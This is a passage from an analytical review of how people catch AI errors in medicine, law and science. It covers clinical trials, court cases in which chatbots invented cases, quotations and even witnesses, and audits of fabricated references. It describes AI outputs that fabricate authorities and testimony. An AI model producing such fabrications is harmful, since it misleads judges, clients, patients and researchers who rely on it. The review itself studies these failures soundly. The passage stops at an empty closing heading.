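The clearest figures on experience come from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, summarized in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct; 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among the moderately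 experienced, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

Experience therefore helped, but the experts still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The "AI" was a simulation that gave only a category on a scale, whereas a language model can also explain its answer. A fluent explanation might make wrong advice more persuasive, or it might contain flaws that an expert could spot.

### Help with diagnosis and treatment

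Results are better, though uneven, when the advice is the model's normal output. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians GPT-4 and left the rest with conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

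*AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials with more encouraging results. In one, also by Goh's group, physicians using GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the other, by Everett and colleagues, AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Physicians working with the AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in either trial.

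The largest gain came from a randomized trial of GPT-4o in Pakistan. LUMS, a university in Lahore, reports that the 58 physicians first had 20 hours of training in using AI and recognizing its mistakes. Those with GPT-4o averaged 71%, compared with 43% for those with their usual online resources. The training may explain why this gain was so much larger than the 2 points in Goh and colleagues' trial. But the model was newer, and physicians who score 43% without AI have far more room to improve than physicians who score 74%.

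Written cases probably make the model look better than it would in a clinic. Whoever writes the case has already examined the patient, picked out the relevant facts and described them clearly, which someone in a clinic would still have to do.

### The safety check in Penda Health's clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, do most of the work. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks the record as the officer fills it in and comments automatically, with a red alert for the most serious problems.

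OpenAI reports that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in an early study of 39,849 visits. OpenAI supplied the model and was a partner in the research. The figures measure errors in care, which do not always determine whether a patient recovers.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, therefore tracked what happened to patients. Between April and July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which by then used GPT-4o. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

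Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinical officer had the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose officer did not. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment changed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups of patients were spread differently across clinics. One clinic contributed 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it. A large benefit is unlikely, and the trial was too small to detect a modest one.

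When experts reviewed the records of 2,000 consultations, the odds that they would rate the diagnosis as appropriate were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. The model cost about four cents per patient, less than the clinics saved on antibiotics. The researchers found no sign that the tool caused serious harm, though such events were too rare for the trial to rule it out.

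In the trial's clinics, officers ignoring good advice was a much bigger problem than officers trusting bad advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those 716 included every case of full compliance and every case of doubtful advice, officers set aside some or all of a sound warning without good reason in at least 439.

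### Members of the public

Untrained users miss even more of the information a model can provide. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use at home. Each participant received one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as one in which a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions they were considering and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

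Given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The comparison group, who mostly relied on web searches or their own knowledge, chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models and named relevant conditions more often.

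Part of the loss occurred before the models answered. In conversations with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added symptoms later in only 7 of those. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

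The rest of the loss came afterwards, when participants decided which conditions to list. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions.

Replacing the participants with a language model that played the patient did not reproduce these results. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. Fan and colleagues' test of cited claims, HalluHard, also uses a model to play the user, so its results may not carry over to conversations with real lawyers or doctors.

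Bean and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. Doctors also know which symptoms to mention, so professionals should make fewer errors at the first stage. They can still make errors at the second, where the dermatologists missed 61 answers.

### Law students with two kinds of tool

Studies of legal work similarly found gains in speed first and gains in quality later. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

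In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources. The 127 students each completed six assignments, such as a client email, a memo and a contract. They did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent. Law firms and the two universities involved paid for the research, and the vendors provided free access.

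LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that o1-preview raised quality by about 10% to 28% on four of the six assignments and Vincent by 8% to 15%. Neither improved the one contract, a non-disclosure agreement. Both tools saved time on five assignments, 12% to 28% with o1-preview and 14% to 37% with Vincent. Most of the improvement was in clarity, organization and professionalism, although o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments. The evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed. Supervising lawyers may take careless prose as a cue to check the law, so better writing without better accuracy could make errors harder to catch.

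The researchers found 11 hallucinations in the work done with o1-preview, 3 in the work done with Vincent and 4 in the work done without AI. Each condition covered about 254 assignments, so the rates were roughly 4.3, 1.2 and 1.6 per 100. vLex, which makes Vincent, advertised the result in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) as "even fewer than humans", but the difference between 3 and 4 is too small to show that Vincent outperforms humans. The difference between 11 and 4 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time if o1-preview had no effect on hallucinations.

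A later trial at Minnesota looked at whether students who use AI understand less. About 100 students wrote a memo summarizing legal materials, half of them with AI. All of them then answered questions and wrote a second memo without it. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that the students who had used AI for the first memo also did better on the later work, probably because a good first memo gave them better notes to work from.

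Everyone then used AI to revise the second memo, and weak memos got better while strong ones got worse. Grades would tend to shift this way even without AI, because a very high grade usually reflects some good luck with the grader, and a very low one some bad luck. The trial had no group that revised by hand, so it can't show how much of the change AI caused.

### Whether people correct biased advice

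Much less is known about bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports that few studies directly compare the fairness of decisions made by people, by AI and by both together, and offers such a comparison from a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched a CV database themselves produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than lists from AI matching alone, and lists tended to be fairer when recruiters deliberated more. This supports giving recruiters time to think, but it does not show that they noticed anything wrong with the AI's lists, since a recruiter can improve the gender balance just by adding her own candidates.

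A randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues came closer to a direct test. According to *AI Consilium*, clinicians became less accurate when they received systematically biased AI recommendations, and visual explanations did not solve the problem. That result concerns accuracy on individual cases. To test whether reviewers correct unequal treatment, a trial would have to build a known gap between two groups into the model's advice and measure how much of the gap remained in the reviewers' decisions. Reviewers usually can't see bias in a single case, so there is little reason to expect them to correct much of it unless they also see figures for each group.

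### What surveys can add

Trials cover a few tasks over a few hours, whereas surveys can cover months of ordinary work. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) includes a survey of clinicians about the hallucinations they had encountered when using language models in practice or research, and maps the reported incidents by country. Such reports can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to test for, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often errors occur.

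Survey results can be skewed because people choose whether to answer. Suppose 30% of doctors have seen a hallucination, and they are four times as likely as their colleagues to fill in a survey about hallucinations. Then 63% of the replies will report one. The question "Have you ever seen a hallucination?" also mostly measures how much a doctor uses the model, because a doctor who has asked 500 questions, with a 1% chance of a hallucination each time, has a 99% chance of having received at least one. Doctors also can't report the hallucinations they fail to notice, which are the dangerous ones.

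People's accounts of a tool may also differ from how they use it. Agweyu and colleagues cite interviews and other research in the same clinics, where officers described AI Consult as an aid that made them more thorough. But in the trial, officers fully followed fewer than one in five red alerts.

### The argument over human review

Many companies and hospitals answer concerns about AI errors by promising that a person will check the output. The trials give some support to this safeguard. Dermatologists who had the right answer kept it about 65% of the time when CORA contradicted them, so they were not simply deferring to it. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, some doctors received a chatbot's assessment before the consultation, and a classifier could hardly tell their notes from other doctors' notes. The researchers consider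 this compelling evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot, but it is weaker than that because doctors who already agreed with the chatbot would have written the same notes either way.

The opposing argument is that review gets worse as models get better, because people stop looking for errors they rarely find and the remaining errors are harder to recognize. The mammogram study is consistent with the first reason, since its radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, but no participants started differently for comparison. A proper test would give different reviewers models with different error rates. CORA's well-cited wrong answers are better evidence for the second reason.

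Warnings and training seem to help only partly. Scientific American describes a Boston University experiment in which researchers warned students about ChatGPT's weaknesses. Students then checked its summaries of academic sources more often, but the warning about mathematics had no significant effect. Some said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and others blamed the time limit, which professionals also face.

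Long-term use of AI may also erode the skill professionals need to review its output. Medical Economics mentions signs of this among endoscopists who had used AI-assisted colonoscopy. The Minnesota students showed no such decline, but they used AI for a single task rather than for months.

Better models can leave fewer uncaught errors even if people review their output less carefully. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 2%. At the old rate, reviewers who missed 35% of errors let through errors in 3.5% of outputs. If they stopped checking entirely with the better model, that figure would still fall to 2%. For reviewers who missed only 5% of errors, it would rise from 0.5% to 2%. Complacency therefore does the most harm where review now works best, such as in a pharmacy where a second person checks every dose.

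As models improve, physicians who overrule them are also more likely to be wrong. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone. Physicians may still be needed, however, because the comparisons with AI alone in the trials above mostly used written cases, and Bean and colleagues' results show how much a model's performance can fall when it has to get the facts from a person. A physician who examines the patient and supplies those facts makes a contribution that scores on written cases don't measure.

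The models named in these trials (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, Llama-4 Scout and o1-preview) date from 2025 or earlier. Today's leading models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, so reviewers probably encounter fewer errors than these participants did. These trials can't show what share of those errors reviewers catch.

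## Court records of invented legal authorities

Court records show what happens when a professional misses an error in a model's draft and it reaches a judge. The largest collection of these records is the AI Hallucination Cases database. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started it in April 2025 after noticing how little data there was on the subject.

### How a case gets into the database

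Charlotin includes a decision if the court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI model made up. An accusation from the opposing party isn't enough, though he makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use remained unconfirmed. Fake citations are the most common entry, but false quotations, misdescribed judgments and invented exhibits also count. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. By late November 2026 he had collected 2,334 cases.

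Evidence that a model was involved is often indirect. Of 50 entries dated 19 to 29 May 2026, six name a tool, such as ChatGPT, and five leave the tool unidentified. The other 39 list AI use only as "implied". A judge who can't find a cited case may reasonably suspect a chatbot, but people also get authorities wrong without AI. Schwarcz and colleagues found four such errors in work that law students in their trial had done without it. Some of the 39 may therefore be human mistakes.

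Of the same 50 entries, 43 are American. Robert reports that Charlotin attributes this to American court information being easier to get. Coverage elsewhere can depend on a single contributor, as in Canada, where all six entries credit Courtready. A country where nobody sends in cases will therefore appear to have fewer than it does.

### Whether invented citations are becoming rarer

The number of recorded cases fell during 2026. The fourth-quarter figure below runs to 23 November at the latest, so the true daily pace may be slightly higher.

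| Quarter of 2026 | Recorded cases | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| First | 462 | 5.1 |
| Second | 435 | 4.8 |
| Third | 376 | 4.1 |
| Fourth, so far | 117 | 2.2 |

Robert reports that Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. Charlotin also says, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

Late additions could create a false decline, because the newest quarter is always the least complete. The database held 1,522 cases around the end of May and has gained 812 since. At most 493 of those date from the third and fourth quarters, and about 145 more are probably from June. Charlotin therefore added roughly 170 decisions from before June late. Another 59 cases from the third quarter would bring its total up to the second quarter's.

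Delay probably doesn't explain the whole fall, though. When the newest entry in the database was from 29 May, it already held 49 decisions from the ten days up to that date, about the average pace for the entire quarter. Most new decisions therefore seem to be added quickly, and the pace in the fourth quarter is less than half the pace in late May.

Use of AI has also been rising, which makes a falling count more impressive. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier, though summer associates are hardly typical of the people in the database. Not every court has noticed an improvement. The Oregon Judicial Department quotes a 29 April message in which the chief judge of the state's Court of Appeals described "a rapidly escalating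 number of filings" with fabricated authority, but the message concerns one court and predates most of the decline.

A more serious doubt is that the errors may have changed rather than gone away. Of the 50 May entries, 42 involve an invented case, law or other material, six involve only false quotations or misdescribed real cases, and two don't specify the error. The database mostly records errors that a quick search can expose. In Fan and colleagues' research questions, models with web search gave far fewer bad references but still made many unsupported claims. If legal tools improve in the same way, the database's count will fall faster than the number of unreliable briefs.

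Two recent cases fit this pattern. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, removed a lawyer from a drug-trafficking appeal after he used CoCounsel, a professional tool from Westlaw. His briefs contained quotations that appear in no legal authority and misrepresented case law, according to Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'*. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026) reports that the court also refused to pay him for the appeal. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. Two cases can't establish a trend. The fall in invented citations is probably real, but there is no comparable count of misdescribed cases to show whether filings have become more accurate overall.

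### Who files them

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford analysis by Pfefferkorn, used the database to examine American cases from June 2023 to early October 2025. People representing themselves accounted for 160 cases (58%) and lawyers for 114. Their share had barely changed by May 2026, at 24 of the 43 American entries (56%).

Of the law firms involved, 90% were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Such firms make up much of the American legal profession, and Pfefferkorn points out that their lawyers often work without enough time or support. A large firm may also have someone who catches a fake case before it is filed, so the figure doesn't prove that lawyers at small firms are more careless. Of the 34 lawyer cases that identified a tool, 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved Westlaw's AI products, so paying for legal software did not always prevent these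 errors.

The pattern is similar in the UK. A tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 entries in October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of them to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Employment tribunals account for 24%, more than any other court or tribunal.

The British total and Charlotin's can't be used to compare the two countries, because Lee includes suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones and counts entries rather than separate judgments. He also warns that his percentages are not rates of error or misconduct. When he wrote about his first case in February 2025, he knew of only two or three in the UK and expected better technology to solve the problem, but he now says he was wrong. His tracker may simply have become better at finding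 cases, but it doesn't support the idea that the problem is nearly over in Britain.

### A brief full of invented cases

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) was the first of these cases to become widely known. Roberto Mata had sued an airline over a knee injury from a serving cart. When the airline asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had sued too late, his lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases and told the judge, who asked for copies. Mata's lawyers sent him opinions that ChatGPT had also written.

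Hicks recounts that Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and ordered them to write to the real judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. He dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late, so Mata would probably have lost even without the fake cases.

### A murder appeal with invented witnesses

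ChatGPT invented evidence in a New Mexico murder appeal. Oscar Sandoval had been sentenced to life for murdering the mother of his children and was appealing his conviction. His lawyer, Stephen Aarons, gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case papers, and assumed that it would produce "a bulletproof summary", according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

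A lawyer held in contempt by the New Mexico Supreme Court had filed a brief containing testimony from four people who had never been witnesses, including two supposed police officers. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), which summarizes the court's order, adds that the brief attributed false testimony to three other people and misrepresented two of the court's own precedents. Exposing the invented witnesses required comparing the brief with the trial record, because looking up the cases it cited would not have revealed them. Internet For Lawyers, a training provider, says that the court itself discovered the invented testimony.

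In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held Aarons in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him for discipline. It also barred him from appearing before it until any disciplinary proceedings end. Aarons admitted that he had not told his client about the false material or the contempt proceedings. The court appointed a public defender for Sandoval and struck every brief in the appeal, so both sides must start their written arguments again while Sandoval serves his sentence.

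### A dispute in which both sides cited fake cases

Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, over legal fees. In late 2025 the two sides filed three briefs that cited six non-existent cases, four from the city's lawyers and two from Withers's. Neither side had challenged the other's citations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi found the problem when it could not locate the cases, and its *Order to Show Cause* (2025) required the lawyers to bring two copies of each case to a hearing.

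The two out-of-state lawyers who had written the briefs admitted using AI without checking its output. The *Sanctions Order* issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi on 8 June 2026 describes in unusual detail how this happened. The judge found that the city's lawyer had used research software she knew was not designed to cover Mississippi. Her firm's written policy required lawyers to verify the software's output, and most of the professional courses she took in 2025 had covered AI. Like the physicians' course in the Pakistani trial, that training did not prevent the error. She argued that her statements of law were correct even though the cases were fake, but the judge dismissed this as luck.

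Withers's lawyer said she had not known that AI could invent cases, but the judge didn't believe her. Two months after the hearing, the lawyer filed two bankruptcy court documents that also relied on non-existent law. The local lawyer on each side had signed a brief without checking the citations, so the second signature on every brief provided no real check.

The judge fined the four lawyers $8,000 in total, removed them all from the case, and barred the two who had used AI from her court for two years. She had already cancelled the trial, and the clients now had 60 days to find new lawyers. Withers risked having his claim dismissed if he neither found a new lawyer nor chose to represent himself.

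After the court raised concerns, Withers's local lawyer checked every citation in his side's filings. She found a fake quotation and other misstatements of law beyond the two cases the court had listed. The judge had examined the file closely enough to catch six fake cases, but these subtler errors came to light only when the lawyer looked for them.

### Invented material in judges' own rulings

Some judges have also issued rulings that contained invented material. American trial judges often ask the winning side to draft an order for them to sign. In *Payne v. State*, Land (2026), writing for the Georgia Supreme Court, describes a prosecutor who drafted most of an order denying a new trial to Hannah Payne, who had been sentenced to life in prison plus 13 years for murder and other crimes. The trial judge issued the order, which cited non-existent cases. Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026) reports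 that the prosecutor later apologized for not verifying the AI-generated citations.

The Georgia Supreme Court cancelled the order and sent the case back for a fresh decision on whether Payne should have a new trial. It also suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026).

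In July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in schools and colleges. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and quoted four phrases that do not appear in the law. It also cited statements from four people who, the appeals court later wrote, "may not even exist". Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, which the court then published by mistake (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

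The state's lawyers pointed out the errors within two days. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version that still cited a non-existent case, which the news site Mississippi Today questioned that month. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court cancelled his later injunction and gave the case to another judge. It imposed no sanction on Wingate, whereas lawyers who file invented citations can face fines and disciplinary proceedings.

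*Trial Court Decides Case Based On AI-Hallucinated Caselaw* (Willison, 2025) links to an earlier ruling based on fake cases, which an appeals court also stopped. A May 2026 California entry in Charlotin's database lists both a lawyer and a judge as having used AI, and an appeals court reversed that judgment too. All these errors came to light because someone challenged the ruling. A person without a lawyer who loses because of an invented precedent may not know to check it, and may never appeal.

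### Why a total is not a rate

Court records are good evidence that invented authorities cause harm. They document wasted work for opponents, cancelled trials, and clients who lose their lawyers through no fault of their own. They can't give an error rate, because the total depends on three things that nobody has measured:

$$\text{recorded cases} = \text{AI-assisted filings} \times \text{share with invented material} \times \text{share of those that courts notice and record}$$

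The database's 2,334 cases could reflect a low or a high error rate. If people have filed 2 million documents with help from AI, and courts recorded every one that contained invented material, the rate would be about 0.1%. If people have filed only 200,000, and courts recorded one in ten of the faulty ones, it would be about 12%. Charlotin's view that there aren't many cases is fair as a description of what courts have recorded, but that total doesn't establish how often errors occur.

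After lawyers at Butler Snow cited five hallucinated cases while defending a former prison official in Alabama, the firm hired another firm to check the work of the five lawyers involved. Twenty-eight lawyers examined more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other false references, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. The result is reassuring about those five lawyers, but it isn't an error rate for AI-assisted work, because the filings went back to April 2023 and the count doesn't separate those written with AI from the rest.

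### Why bias and leakage rarely reach the record

An invented citation is easier to expose than other failures in a legal matter. It is quick to look up, and its readers have a reason to check it. The opposing lawyer wants to find mistakes, and the judge has to read the brief anyway.

| Failure | What would expose it | Who is likely to look |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | A search for its name or number | Opposing lawyer or judge |
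| False quotation from a real case | A search of the judgment | Opposing lawyer or judge |
| Real case that doesn't support the point | Reading the judgment | Opposing lawyer or judge, with enough time |
| Invented testimony | Comparison with the trial record | Opposing lawyer or appeal court |
| Biased advice | Comparison of advice to many similar clients | Usually nobody |
| Leaked client information | Knowing that the information was secret and where it came from | Usually nobody |

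Suppose a law firm's model advises one injured client to accept a $40,000 settlement and another to hold out for $50,000, though their cases differ only in that the clients' names suggest different ethnic groups. Neither client sees the other's advice, so a court would learn about the gap only if someone collected the advice given to many clients, compared similar cases and brought a claim.

Leakage can be even harder to trace. If the firm's AI assistant reveals the lowest settlement a client would accept in an email to the other side, the recipient can profit from saying nothing, even if professional rules require her to report the mistake. The client sees only a disappointing settlement, and no judge reads the email because the case has settled.

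## Audits of AI tools and documents in real use

Court records contain only the errors that somebody noticed. An auditor can check every document in a collection or sample and calculate an error rate. Laboratory tests also produce error rates, but most measure a model's raw output. An audit of finished documents counts the errors that remain after people have edited and reviewed the text.

### Invented references in scientific papers

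*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, which holds journal articles in medicine and biology, and from three collections of preprints (papers that authors post without waiting for peer review).

The checking software first looks up each title in two large databases, allowing for small differences such as a few wrong letters. This matched 95.1% of the references. For the rest, a language model removes news articles, government reports and other non-academic sources, and extracts the title again in case the software misread it. That left 1.54% unmatched. The last step is a search of Google Scholar, where a reference passes if the paper itself is listed or at least three records mention the title. Zhao and colleagues require three because a single mention could come from the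 paper that contains the invented reference.

A title that fails every step may still be real. Databases miss obscure works and software misreads titles, and both happened before ChatGPT existed. The researchers therefore subtract the share of references that were already unmatched in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release:

$$\text{hallucinated references} = \text{all references} \times (\text{unmatched share now} - \text{unmatched share in November 2022})$$

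Suppose the share of unmatched references rises from 0.3% to 0.7%. Of 100,000 new references, 700 are unmatched. Ordinary errors account for 300 of them, and the researchers attribute the other 400 to AI, though they can't identify which 400. They also adjust for changes in which journals and other venues people cite.

| Collection | Main subjects | Estimated share hallucinated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
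|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social science, law | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine, biology | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Nearly two thirds of the month's total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers checked a 10% sample and apparently scaled up the result. Their data end in August 2025. To estimate 146,932 hallucinated citations for the whole year, they assumed that the growth continued until December.

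The subtraction works only if ordinary errors stayed about as common as they were in 2022. Two checks support that assumption. Students searched the web for 100 unmatched references from each collection, and the share they judged to be invented roughly matched the calculation. Fields whose papers showed more signs of AI writing also tended to have more hallucinated references (correlation 0.44).

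The total is probably too low because the researchers excluded the 18.2% of references that had no title, and their method accepts a real title with the wrong authors. The method also counts only reference failures, not content failures.

Smaller audits found the same trend. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an audit of 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences. The share of papers with a hallucinated reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. In *GhostCite* (2026), about 1% of 56,381 papers on AI and computer security contained an invalid citation, and the problem grew by 80.9% in 2025. None of these audits can show whether the rise has continued. The fall in recorded court cases during 2026 suggests it may not have, but scientists and litigants use different tools and face different checks.

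Hallucinated references are far less common in published papers than in laboratory tests. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models hallucinated 19.9% to 91.4% of the references they generated. The rates in published papers are presumably lower because authors still find most of their references without AI and remove some of the fake ones.

The remaining fake references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. A few fraudulent papers therefore can't explain the increase, and glancing at a reference list isn't enough to spot an affected paper.

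Less experienced authors were more likely to cite papers that don't exist. On arXiv papers with these citations, the last author, often the senior researcher, had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than the last author on similar papers without them. In PubMed Central, the gap was 27.4%. Newcomers are less likely to be suspicious when they don't recognize a supposedly important paper. Small teams also had higher rates of nonexistent citations, and they have fewer people to check references.

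### Credit for papers nobody wrote

Hallucinated references often name real scientists. Zhao and colleagues linked the names in arXiv papers' references to author profiles. The scientists named in hallucinated references had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in real references from similar papers.

They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names. This relative increase of 7.6% implies a rise from about 84% to 91%. The researchers call this finding suggestive, and it is weaker than the finding on prominence because software guessed each person's gender from a first name.

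Experiments support the finding on prominence. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* describes one in which GPT-4o suggested 274,000 references for 10,000 papers. About 90% of the references that existed were among the 10% most cited papers in their field. In the audit, the real references in papers with hallucinations also favored prominent authors. This pattern probably affects careers more than the hallucinated references do, because there are far more real references. But it is harder to call unfair, because a famous paper may be famous for good reason.

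### How many pass moderation and journal review

Moderators at arXiv screen submissions but do not review them fully. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 submissions that the moderators had rejected and found a hallucination rate of 2.2% by August 2025, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. The moderators were not looking for fake references, but papers that contain them tend to have other faults, which are the usual reason for rejection. Because arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, an estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references were still in accepted papers.

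To test whether journals catch hallucinated references, the researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions. They estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. This estimate excludes papers that journals rejected, so it measures only how often such references stay in accepted papers despite the chances authors, reviewers and editors have to remove them.

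The most prestigious tenth of journals had markedly lower rates and the least prestigious tenth markedly higher ones, but there was no steady pattern in between. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, on a separate audit in *The Lancet*, helps explain why reviewers miss fake references. The fakes fitted the topic, followed the correct format and named real researchers. Reviewers also seldom check references. Systematic reviews have found errors of some kind in about a quarter of the references in medical journals.

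A fake citation in a published paper can mislead people who never used AI. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, warns that later researchers may rely on a paper whose evidence doesn't exist, especially in reviews that summarize a whole field. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of non-existent works listed in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. Someone who looks up such a title will find an entry and may conclude the work is real.

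### Medical chatbots in an online store

Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, audited medical chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store, where anyone can offer a version of ChatGPT with their own instructions. In January 2026 they searched the store for 171 medical terms and removed irrelevant results by hand, which left 6,233 chatbots. OpenAI limits how many prompts a user can send, so they tested 1,500: the 1,000 with the most conversations, 250 chosen at random from the middle of that ranking, and 250 from the bottom.

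Each chatbot was given a diagnostic question from a medical exam, repeated five times. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy, completeness, citations, reasoning and consistency with the question. Scores fell below 0.8 for 25% of chatbots in the top tier, 22% in the middle and 30% at the bottom. The paper's abstract puts the bottom and middle tiers at highest risk, but the middle tier did best on this measure. With only 250 chatbots in each of those two tiers, even the gap between them, the largest of the three, is barely statistically significant.

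An answer could get a low score without containing a hallucination, for example by being incomplete or poorly sourced. Five chatbots scored zero because they declined to give medical advice. Human reviewers largely agreed with the automatic scores, but the bigger problem is that one question can't establish how reliable a medical chatbot is.

Among the 1,000 most used chatbots, the correlation between this score and the number of conversations was −0.03, and correlations with positive and negative reviews were also close to zero. Patients therefore can't rely on popularity to find an accurate chatbot. The result is weaker evidence that users fail to notice errors, because most chatbots scored high and a score based on one question depends heavily on chance, which would hide a modest link between popularity and accuracy.

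The privacy violations in this audit concern missing or inadequate policies. Of the 170 chatbots that could exchange data with outside services, 97 (57%) had no accessible privacy policy. Most of those 97 named no outside site, and the rest had links that were broken or led to unhelpful pages. Ogundoyin and colleagues were able to extract 38 policies, and nearly 70% of them failed an automatic check for basics such as who receives the data. This is reason for patients to worry about typing in a diagnosis, but the researchers did not test for data leakage, so it isn't evidence that anyone's diagnosis leaked.

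### AI scribes in clinics

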